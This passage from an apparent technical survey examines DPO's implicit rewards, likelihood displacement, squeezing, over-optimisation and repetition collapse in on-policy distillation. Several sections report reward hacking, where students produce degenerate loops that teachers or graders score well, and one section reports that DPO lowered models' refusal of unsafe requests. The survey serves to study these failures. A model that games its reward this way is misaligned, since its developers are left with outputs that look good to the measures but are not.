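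One experiment used Pythia models that summarise Reddit posts. It measured the probability that each reward assigned to people's actual choices between new pairs of summaries, where guessing gives 0.5. With 1.4 billion parameters, the explicit reward model scored 0.593, a reward based on log-likelihood alone scored 0.567, and DPO's implicit reward scored 0.526. The order was the same with 2.8 billion parameters. A small β may explain part of the gap, because it shrinks the differences between rewards and pulls these probabilities towards 0.5 even when the ranking is right.

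Swamy and colleagues' main experiments compared policies. GPT-4o preferred summaries from a policy trained with DPO on human preferences to human-written ones 49.7% of the time. They then sampled new summaries from this policy, ranked them with an explicit reward model trained on the same preferences, and ran DPO again on the best and worst. This raised the win rate to 59.3%, compared with 52.2% after a second pass over the original data. The explicit model had therefore learned something from the preferences that DPO had missed.

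If the extra round helps because writing is harder than judging, the benefit should vanish when the two are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. With two-word summaries, the extra round raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The other task used ROUGE-L as the measure of quality, which counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary that the model can't see. To judge by this measure, a model would have to know the reference, and then it could write it out. The extra round didn't improve the score, which was 0.354 before and 0.352 after.

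Razin and colleagues reject the explanation that implicit rewards rank poorly because the model must also learn to write responses. They cite the earlier experiment with routes through graphs, which the model could judge but not produce. Checking such a route is easy but finding one is computationally hard, so any handicap from having to learn to write should have been largest here. Yet the explicit model was 98.0% accurate, slightly less than the implicit reward.

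The experiment does not prove that learning to judge this way takes no more data in general, which is what Swamy and colleagues are arguing about. The graph task also avoids the problem of wording, because every route is a list of the same ten numbers.

The experiments of Swamy and colleagues do not separate the two explanations either. One task uses two-word summaries, which leave little room for paraphrase, and the other uses ROUGE-L, which scores matching words, so a reward that depends on wording would be at little disadvantage in either. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may explain why policies trained with DPO perform worse than those trained with an explicit reward model. Wording is the better-supported explanation for the ranking errors, because the paraphrase tests changed the wording but kept the meaning.

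### Rewards read from the logits

Some researchers argue that no preference data is needed, because ordinary training already leaves a usable reward in the model's logits. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof of this from *Generalist Reward Models* (2025), which calls it the endogenous reward. The proof treats writing as a series of decisions, one per token, and assumes that the training text comes from an expert who chooses almost optimally. Under these assumptions, the logit of a token equals the long-run value $Q(s,a)$ of choosing token $a$ after the text $s$.

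The value of the position itself is $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, and since the model's probabilities come from its logits, $\log \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The reward for one token is its long-run value minus the value of the position it leads to:

$$r_t = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_{t+1}) = \log \pi(y_t|s_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$$

When these are added up over a response, each intermediate $V$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the value after the final token is zero, what remains is

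$$\sum_t r_t = \log \pi(y|x) + V(s_1)$$

Gu and colleagues start from this total. Since $V(s_1)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, the endogenous reward ranks those answers exactly as the summed log-likelihood does. In the earlier example with three candidate responses, it would rank the five-token answer first and the good 400-token answer last.

The proof does not rule this out, because it depends on the assumption about the expert. If a few documents in the training data are empty or consist of stock phrases, those count as expert choices too under the theory. *LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that, in reasoning, the endogenous reward favours statistically likely steps over logically sound ones. Its remedy is to sample several solutions, keep those that pass a final check, and reward the policy for staying close to what the remaining solutions have in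 common. The paper reports reasoning accuracy 8.5% to 14.2% above that of standard endogenous rewards. The final check adds information that is not in the logits, so the improvement is weak evidence for a reward based on logits alone.

Another problem is that the rewards for individual tokens are partly arbitrary. Adding 5 to every logit after some prefix leaves the probabilities unchanged, so next-token training doesn't favor either set of logits. But the addition raises $V$ at that point by 5, which lowers the previous token's reward by 5 and raises the next token's reward by 5. The total for the response stays the same.

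Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a training method that constrains these values. To the usual loss of $-\log \pi(y_t|s_t)$ they add a penalty:

$$\lambda\,\big(V(s_t) + \log \pi(y_t|s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)^2$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later value. With $\gamma = 1$, the expression in brackets is the token's reward, so the penalty discourages extreme rewards on the training text and the arbitrary shifts that would cause them. Setting $\lambda$ to zero recovers ordinary training. On summarisation and maths tasks, the paper's inverse reinforcement learning methods matched or improved on ordinary fine-tuning and produced more varied text. The paper suggests that the extracted rewards could help with later preference training, but describes its analysis of them as a first step.

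### What ranking accuracy leaves out

Accuracy on fixed pairs shows which response got the higher reward but not by how much. Razin and colleagues also measured this margin, scaled by the spread of each model's rewards. The margin was larger for explicit models in every category, even where they ranked less accurately. For models trained on chat and tested on new subjects, it averaged 0.807 for explicit models and 0.726 for implicit ones. Earlier theoretical work by some of the same researchers found that reinforcement learning makes slow progress when rewards vary little between responses, so the more accurate reward is not necessarily the better one to train on.

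Accuracy also barely reflects rare mistakes, which optimisation can make common. Suppose one response in a thousand is a repetition loop, and the reward scores every loop 1.0 higher than any ordinary response. A test of 200 random pairs would probably contain no loops, and even in a very large test, loops would lower accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Choosing the highest-scoring of 25 samples would return a loop about 2.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a loop by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so about 96% of responses would be loops at the optimum.

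Implicit rewards have so far been useful under light optimisation. Swamy and colleagues used each kind of reward to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. The explicit model made the best choices and DPO's implicit reward the worst, but even the implicit reward's choices were better than random samples from the DPO policy. Lin and colleagues started from a DPO-trained Gemma model with a 10.09% win rate against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark, then trained it for two more rounds on its own new responses, labelled by a reward. The win rate rose to 13.86% with an explicit model and to 11.13% with the implicit reward. Neither policy collapsed, although two rounds may be too few to expose a reward that fails only on rare text.

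A pair also counts as correct when training has made both responses less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability fell more. The lost probability must go to other responses, which a test on fixed pairs does not measure.

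## Where does preference training on an implicit reward send probability?

DPO's loss depends on a pair of responses only through the difference between their implicit rewards. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

This formula does not determine how much total probability the two responses should have, or what should happen to the other responses. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and the training data compare two of them.

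| | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Policy A | 0.89 | 0.0089 | 0.1011 |
| Policy B | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.9596 |

Policies A and B both make the preferred response 100 times as probable as the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards differ by 0.1 × log 100 = 0.46 for both, and the loss is 0.49, down from 0.69 before training. Yet policy A usually generates the preferred response, while policy B generates the unseen one 96% of the time. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.61 nats for A and 1.41 nats for B, so the KL penalty in the original reinforcement learning objective would be larger for B, but DPO's loss has no separate KL penalty.

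Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and does not sample from the policy, so it cannot reach B by sampling the unseen response and scoring it highly, as can happen in reward hacking. The unseen response gains only the probability that the other two lose, and its implicit reward rises because its probability rises.

### Many policies with the same loss

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compare DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses from the policy and here scores them with an explicit reward model. They prove that every policy PPO can find from a set of preferences also minimises DPO's loss, but that PPO cannot find every policy that minimises DPO's loss. In their example, the reference model gives zero probability to a response that is missing from the preference data. DPO's loss still allows a policy that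 writes this response 90% of the time, whereas the KL penalty prevents PPO's policy from writing it.

The counterexample depends on that exact zero. Real language models give every response some probability, and in that case any policy that minimises DPO's loss is also the best policy for some explicit reward that fits the pairs equally well. Any practical advantage of PPO must therefore come from something else, such as how explicit reward models score unseen responses. In a small test with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty on the responses it sampled.

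Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give a more general reason in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Each preference pair constrains only the difference between two responses' implicit rewards, and there are far more possible responses than pairs, so infinitely many policies can share the lowest loss. They trained a small network to choose one of three actions at each step, using a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions, all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

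More data would resolve many of these cases, but not all. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO can learn the wrong reward even with unlimited preference data and an exactly minimised loss. Whether it does depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

### Rewards that grow without limit

Preference datasets often contain only one label per pair, so the preferred response wins 100% of the observed comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model can match that rate only if the gap between the two rewards is infinite. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch et al., 2024) proves that DPO's loss therefore keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β. The proof assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set each response's probability separately. In the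 limit, rejected responses have zero probability, while preferred responses can have any probability above zero.

With β = 0.1, a predicted preference of 99% requires a reward gap of 4.6, or 46 nats between the log-ratios. A preferred response that starts with a log-likelihood of −20 nats can gain at most 20, so the rejected response has to lose at least 26, which is always possible because log-likelihood has no lower bound.

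Fisch and colleagues show how this can produce a repetition loop, using a model that ignores word order and gives each word a fixed probability. Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally probable at first, and "the cat sat" is labeled as preferred to "the dog sat". The sentences differ only in "cat" and "dog", so training raises the logit of "cat" and lowers that of "dog" by the same amount. When each has moved by 3, the preferred sentence is 403 times as probable as the rejected one. But after a brief rise, the preferred sentence's probability has fallen from 1.6% to 0.2%, while that of "cat cat cat" has risen from 1.6% to 75%. In real language models, a word's probability depends on the words before it, so the example shows only that this outcome is possible under the loss.

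Their remedy, reward distillation, brings back an explicit reward model $r$ and trains the policy so that its implicit rewards differ by the same amount as the explicit ones:

$$\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}{\pi(y_2|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}\right)^2$$

The explicit rewards are finite, so the gap stops growing once it reaches the target. Policies A and B would both fit a target of 0.46 perfectly, so that alone would not separate them. But the explicit model can score responses that nobody has labelled. If it scored the unseen response 0.15 below the preferred one, and training included that pair too, only policy A would fit. Fisch and colleagues prove that with pairs covering every possible response, distillation finds the policy that reinforcement learning would ideally reach.

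The experiments used preferences between summaries with a deliberate length bias. Distillation beat DPO and IPO when the data favoured shorter summaries, although the quality measure tended to favour longer ones. On an ordinary dataset of helpful answers, distillation from a single reward model and DPO each won 48.2% of direct comparisons. These tests measured quality under biased and unbiased labels, so the case that distillation prevents collapse is mainly mathematical.

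### Preferred responses that become less probable

Preferred responses often lose probability during DPO along with the rejected ones. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the drop in the preferred responses' probability. This drop is harmless if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as rewordings.

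They showed that probability can also move to responses with the opposite meaning. In one experiment, they trained models to prefer one single-token response over another on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but harmless variants such as "yes" gained.

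Unlike the earlier analysis of ranking errors, this explanation lets training change the hidden representations as well. The output matrix has a row of numbers for each token, and DPO moves the hidden representation in the direction of the preferred token's row minus the rejected token's row. Other tokens gain if their rows point the same way. Suppose each row were a single number for agreement, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is +1, and moving the hidden representation by that amount changes the logits of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by 1, −1 and −2. "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Training also adjusts the row for "No" in its favour, which offsets some of this.

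Displacement should therefore be worst when the two responses are similar in the model's hidden representations. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of those representations over the tokens of each response, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with

$$\langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, chosen by this score. Preferred responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The amount of text the two responses shared did not predict how much probability the preferred response lost.

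In the most worrying result, training two chat models to refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and a judge model marked refusals as better. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the requests, and a separate reward model picked the winner. DPO on these pairs cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models had written the responses themselves, so unfamiliar training text can't explain the drop. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rates instead.

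Displacement is not always harmful. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, so much of the displaced probability there probably goes to acceptable answers.

### The squeezing effect

A rejected response that is already improbable causes a different problem, which Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the squeezing effect. It comes from softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. Suppose training takes a step of size $s$ to make token $y$ less probable. If only the output layer changes, the logits change by

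$$\Delta z_y = -s\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = s\,p_i \;\text{ for every other token } i$$

Each of the other tokens gains in proportion to the probability it already has, so the most probable token gains most.

For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.0999, and the rejected token has 0.0001. After a step with $s = 1$, the probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.063 and 0.00002. The rejected token had only 0.0001 to lose, so nearly all of the top token's gain of 0.10 came from the other two tokens, even though neither was rejected in the training pair.

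Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected token always loses probability and that the most probable of the remaining tokens always gains. The other tokens tend to lose probability, more strongly when the distribution is peaked and the rejected token is improbable. The proof leaves out the upward push from the preferred response, which cancels the downward push where both responses have the same preceding text.

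To look for the effect in language models, they trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses, rewordings of both, and other text such as random sentences. All of these log-likelihoods fell during DPO. To find where the probability went, they summed the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in each preferred response. This sum rose from −113 to −63 nats over eight passes through the data.

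They also tested whether making rejected responses more probable before DPO would help. They first trained one copy of a Qwen model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, and another on only the preferred ones. The copy trained on both was worse at first, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge, and its top-token probabilities had risen more slowly. This is good evidence that squeezing harms quality, though the additional training may have helped in other ways.

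Responses sampled from the policy itself should cause less squeezing, because they are rarely so improbable. The refusal experiment shows that this doesn't fully solve the problem, since two probable responses can still be too similar. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon, but these experiments suggest that it can have at least two causes.

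Later work found related behaviour in other settings. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred response gained probability as intended, but so did a non-preferred response that had been probable from the start. A rising curve for preferred responses therefore doesn't rule out a rise for non-preferred ones. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in models that handle both images and text to poorly controlled gradients from "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability, rather than to preference training itself.

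*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) added a term to the loss that rewards the model for keeping preferred responses probable. The implicit reward of preferred responses stayed between −0.072 and 0.052, while that of rejected responses fell to −14.2. The added term seems to have kept preferred responses from becoming much less probable, but almost all of the margin between preferred and rejected responses still came from making the rejected ones less probable.

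Lowering the probability of responses may also have benefits. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the upward and downward parts of DPO's gradient. The downward part had no clear effect on which responses the model moved towards on familiar data, but it did have one on unfamiliar data later in training. The paper suggests this may help explain why DPO generalises better than ordinary fine-tuning.

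### Quality rises, then falls

*Direct Preference Optimization* left open how over-optimisation would appear without a separate reward model. Over-optimisation happens when more training on a reward eventually makes a policy worse. Rafailov and colleagues studied this by training Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. For each model size, they used DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. A smaller β gives the policy a larger KL budget, which lets it move further from the reference model. GPT-4 judged how often the policy's summaries beat those in the dataset.

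For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With large KL budgets, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference model and deteriorated almost immediately. The largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO, which aims for a fixed reward gap.

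With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the win rates roughly followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$. Earlier researchers had found the same formula for reinforcement learning with explicit reward models, so an eventual decline is not peculiar to implicit rewards. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, which means the exact formula deserves little weight.

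In these experiments, a falling likelihood of preferred responses was a poor warning sign of declining win rates. Developers usually train the reference model on the preferred responses first. The average log-ratio for those responses is then roughly $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which becomes negative as soon as the policy moves away from the reference model. Win rates improved as this average began to fall and worsened only after it had fallen further. The implicit reward's ranking accuracy was no better a guide, because it had no visible relationship with the win rate among models of the same size.

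### Loops or fluent mistakes?

The loss is the same whether Policy B writes a repetition loop or an eloquent wrong answer. In the refusal experiment, the models failed fluently by complying with harmful requests. Writing "Yes" in place of "No" is also a fluent failure. Win rates for summaries don't show which kind of failure occurred, since a summary may lose because it is repetitive or because it leaves out the main point.

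Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing makes the model more likely to repeat phrases because it makes the distribution more peaked. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) develops the idea, arguing that probability moves towards frequent tokens and the model gets stuck on them. But the rise from −113 to −63 nats was measured on the top token after prefixes taken from preferred responses, so it shows that the model became more certain without showing that it repeats itself in text it generates.

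*TD-DPO* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It trained models for conversations about autism therapy and found that DPO made them more prone to repetition loops when users pressed them to agree. DPO also lowered the probability of the token that ends a response, which would make it harder for the models to stop. DPO changed the probabilities of tokens shared by the preferred and rejected responses more than necessary, and giving those tokens less weight reduced the problem.

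*ECHO* (2026) tested 17 base models for collapse during preference training. It counted repeated phrases, abnormal lengths, runs of unusual characters and "word-family rings", where the text cycles through words with the same stem. It also scored the outputs with the original base model to catch degenerate text that does not repeat. Fourteen of the models collapsed within six times the base training budget. This is strong evidence that preference training can produce degenerate text in many models, though some runs were much longer than the base budget. The paper traces the collapse to an offset that many hidden representations come to share.

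Collapse can also come early when the task is narrow. *Antislop* (2025) used DPO to train a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model not to overuse certain phrases, with preference pairs that differed only in the final token. The model reached just 40% accuracy on these pairs before its writing deteriorated substantially. A method that stops increasing the preferred token's lead once it reaches a set margin achieved nearly 100% accuracy with little damage. Raising β to 1 also limited the damage, but DPO then suppressed the phrases less effectively.

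DPO can reduce loops if the training pairs include them. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes a deployed system whose model kept repeating itself. Its developers built pairs in which the preferred response was correct and the rejected one repeated a passage 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. DPO on these pairs fixed all three kinds of repetition they had seen, and processing times returned to normal. Because the training data now included loops, the loss directly penalised any increase in their probability relative to the correct answer.

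## Does training on a teacher's log-probabilities produce repetitive text?

On-policy distillation can produce repetitive text. The student writes its own responses and the teacher's log-probabilities score them, so training can search for text that scores well, which DPO can't do because it learns from a fixed set of pairs. Three research groups trained students by on-policy distillation that ended up looping in 30% to 60% of their responses. With other teacher-student pairs, on-policy distillation raised accuracy substantially and caused no loops.

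### Distillation as reinforcement learning

Each token's reward is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, and a standard reinforcement learning update makes tokens with higher rewards more probable. According to Thinking Machines Lab, developers whose code already penalises divergence from a reference model can replace that model with the teacher by changing one line.

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, split the objective into two parts. After a given prefix $h$, minimising the reverse KL divergence is the same as maximising

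$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|h)}[\log \pi_T(a|h)] + H(\pi_\theta(\cdot|h))$$

The first term rewards tokens that are probable under the teacher, and the second rewards the student for keeping its choices varied. The best possible student copies the teacher exactly, so it would repeat itself only as often as the teacher does. VIPER aimed for the same combination, with a video model as the teacher.

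The exact gradient for whole responses credits each token with its own reward and all later rewards, but most developers simplify the update by counting only the token's own reward. Thinking Machines Lab tried including later rewards and saw no improvement. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the simplification lowers the upper bound on the gradient's variance. For a response of $T$ tokens, the bound grows as $T^4$ with later rewards and as $T^2$ without them. Making responses ten times longer therefore multiplies the bound by 10,000 if later rewards are included and by 100 if they are not. However, the simplified update is biased, because the token that leads into a loop gets neither credit nor blame for the loop.

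The reward's average over the student's own text also can't be positive, because it equals minus the reverse KL divergence. Fu and colleagues plotted the rewards at the first training step and found that most of the sampled tokens had negative ones. Cui and colleagues point out that training then mainly lowers probabilities, and lowers them least for tokens with rewards near zero. If the teacher and student assign similar probabilities to the tokens in a long passage, its average reward is close to zero, the highest average a student can expect, whatever the passage contains.

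### Why developers use it

Cui and colleagues report that the developers of several models, including DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, GLM-5, MiMo-V2-Flash and Qwen3, have adopted on-policy distillation. Its main attraction is that it takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the Qwen3 team, who started with a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation, from the same starting score, reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

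In its own experiment, the company first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples written by another model, which brought its score on the same test to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The company estimated that fine-tuning alone would have required about 2 million examples to reach 70%.

The method can also restore lost skills. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B raised it to 83%, and the model's knowledge of the documents improved slightly.

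### Is the reward "unhackable"?

Thinking Machines Lab argues that reverse KL is "unhackable" because a low value means that the student's behaviour is probable under the teacher. This holds if the divergence is exactly zero, because the student and teacher are then the same distribution. But a small student usually can't match a large teacher, so it matters which imperfect student has the lowest divergence. Suppose one student writes sensible 1,000-token solutions, with a divergence from the teacher of 0.1 nats per token, or 100 nats per solution. Another always writes the 2,000-token loop from the earlier example, to which the teacher assigns a log-likelihood of −79.8 nats. The looping student's divergence is 79.8 nats per response, or about 0.04 nats per token, so it has the lower divergence on both measures. Nearly every token in the loop is probable given the text before it, but the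 teacher would almost never produce that text itself. It would write the full loop only about twice in $10^{35}$ attempts.

A student can also move closer to its teacher and get worse without becoming repetitive. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* used JustRL-1.5B as a student, a small model that reinforcement learning had already improved at maths. When the teacher was the same model from before that reinforcement learning, the student lost almost exactly what it had gained. It fell to about the same level when the teacher was a larger model from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student on benchmarks. The reward measures how closely the student resembles the teacher, and here the student became more similar by giving up a better way of solving problems.

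### An early warning

Thinking Machines Lab built partly on *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which distilled GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models into students with 120 million to 7 billion parameters. Some students, especially the small ones, wrote degenerate sentences, such as repeated phrases, that got high scores from the teacher. Gu and colleagues called this reward hacking.

Their method did count later rewards, but its students drifted towards empty responses. Each extra token adds a negative reward on average, so the total favours short responses. The same reward could therefore lead to either repetitive or empty text, both of which are degenerate outputs that score well under raw log-likelihood.

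To discourage repetition, Gu and colleagues sampled each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. If the teacher gives a token almost no probability, the mixture makes it about a fifth less likely than under the student alone. A ten-token phrase in which the teacher gives every token almost no probability would then appear about a ninth as often, since $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. But mixing hardly helps once the text is already looping and the teacher gives a high probability to further repetition.

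They corrected the preference for short responses by dividing the later rewards by the number of tokens they covered, though this could favour long, predictable text. They also reduced noise by computing the expected immediate reward over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token. With all three changes, their students beat those trained with older distillation methods in almost every comparison.

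### Collapse within 30 steps

Three studies from 2026 measured the repetition in detail. All three used maths problems and students with at most 7 billion parameters, and all the models come from the Qwen family or build on it. *Mismatch Matters* leaves open whether its results apply to other tasks, and Cui and colleagues leave open whether theirs apply to other tasks or to larger models.

In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) studied three student-teacher pairs. The students had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the teachers had 7 billion. They fine-tuned the students on 33,000 worked solutions before distilling on another 13,000 problems. At first, accuracy improved and almost no responses were repetitive. About half of the smaller student's responses and 23% of the larger student's reached the length limit.

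Then, within about 30 training steps, the share of responses that reached the length limit rose to nearly 100% for all three students, and the share with highly repetitive endings rose from near zero to between 30% and 60%. The same jump appeared on a separate set of maths problems, where accuracy fell sharply at almost the same step.

Luo and colleagues compressed the last 10,000 characters of each long response with zlib and counted the response as repetitive if those characters shrank more than tenfold. Ordinary English prose shrinks only two- or threefold, so this test detects only extreme repetition. It also misses loops that begin close to the end of a response, so the true share of looping responses was probably higher.

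They also found that repetitive tokens had higher rewards than other tokens throughout training, but early on these tokens were too rare to have much influence. After the collapse, repetitive tokens made up about 30% of all tokens, and their average reward was four to nine times that of the rest. As responses lengthened, both models' log-probabilities rose, but the teacher's rose more, so the average reward jumped while accuracy fell.

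Distillation ended up no better than simpler methods. The 7-billion-parameter student averaged 43.8% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for fine-tuning on all the worked solutions and 45.5% for reinforcement learning with checked answers. Stable-OPD, Luo and colleagues' proposed stabilised version, reached 47.6%.

### The teacher agrees with the loop

*Mismatch Matters* distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without instruction tuning. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of responses with loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after. The teacher's signal was the only reward, so there was no bonus for length or format that could have encouraged long answers.

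After training, the student averaged 6.9% accuracy on nine benchmarks, compared with 36.6% for the teacher. The student's average response grew from about 13,500 tokens to 22,400, and 65.5% of its responses lacked a final answer in the required format.

To see how the teacher scores a loop, the researchers took repeated passages from the student's responses and varied how many times each one appeared in the prefix. They then compared the student's and teacher's predictions for the same following tokens. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence between the two models by a factor of 63. In one rollout, where the student kept repeating "You are a helpful assistant", the median divergence fell to 0.0004 nats. At that rate, a thousand more tokens of the loop would add less than half a nat to the student's penalty.

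The finding that teachers continued 93% of loops came from a separate test. The researchers cut off each looping response 200 tokens after the repetition began and had the teacher generate the next 256 tokens by greedy decoding. They counted the loop as continuing if at least 80% of the eight-token sequences in the teacher's text had appeared in the last 256 tokens of the student's. Greedy decoding encourages loops, so a teacher that sampled its tokens might have continued fewer of them. However, the fall in KL divergence doesn't depend on the decoding method, and it also shows that the teacher's log-probabilities penalize the student little for continuing a loop.

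Fu and colleagues saw the same agreement with a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct student and an OpenThinker3-7B teacher. When the student fell into a loop, the teacher's probabilities for the repeated tokens stayed close to the student's. Distillation still raised the student's average score on five maths benchmarks from 28.2% to 36.4%. A tokenization mismatch, rather than repetition, caused part of the remaining gap to the teacher's 56.0%. The two models split some special markers into different tokens, so the student lost reward for text that the teacher would have written with other tokens. Ignoring those markers raised the average to 40.7%.

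The loops in *Mismatch Matters* ranged from good prose to nonsense. The distilled student answered a question about the domain of a logarithm with a fluent paragraph of mathematics, then repeated it 399 times. On a question about resonance, it found the right answer, then invented and answered 149 more questions. In another case, it ignored the problem and wrote the same meaningless line, with a date and time, 1,322 times. A check for fluency would miss some of these loops, but the examples were selected, so they don't show how common each kind was.

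### Loops that scored well before training

Cui and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student to reproduce a failure reported in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They compared this run with a successful one that used JustRL-1.5B as the teacher and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the student. Both runs lasted 100 rounds. The table shows results on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

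| Run | Model | Accuracy | Reached length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Collapsed | Student before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Collapsed | Student after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |
| Successful | Teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Successful | Student before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Successful | Student after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |

The collapse did not show in the training loss or the reward, which both settled as smoothly as in the successful run. Accuracy even rose slightly. The automatic grader checked the last boxed whole number in a response, so a student model could give the right answer, repeat itself until the length limit and still get credit.

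In the run that collapsed, the rewards favored repetitive text even before training began. Cui and colleagues sampled responses from the untrained student, ranked them by average reward per token and divided them into ten equal groups. The groups with the highest rewards had the most overlong and repetitive responses, and almost none of their answers were correct. One response in the top group consisted almost entirely of "T 10", repeated more than 2,000 times. The teacher's own answers contained no severe repetition, so testing them would not have revealed how it scores repetitive text. The researchers found a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B as teachers.

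The earlier comparison of three responses showed that a per-token average favours long loops. Training doesn't use this average directly, but the student still moved towards the responses that ranked highly. Cui and colleagues compared how training changed the student's log-likelihoods for the top and bottom tenths of the original responses. The gap in favour of the top tenth reached about 26 in the collapsed run, compared with 0.07 in the successful one.

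*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports a partly conflicting result. Even teachers that failed to improve their students gave rewards that correlated overall with correct answers, though the rewards became less reliable later in a response. The two findings may be compatible, because the untrained student in the collapsed run solved only 0.2% of the AIME problems, which left the teacher almost no correct answers to rank highly. Cui and colleagues also reduced the collapse without replacing the teacher, either by ignoring responses that reached the length limit or by starting from a fine-tuned student.

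### The same method without loops

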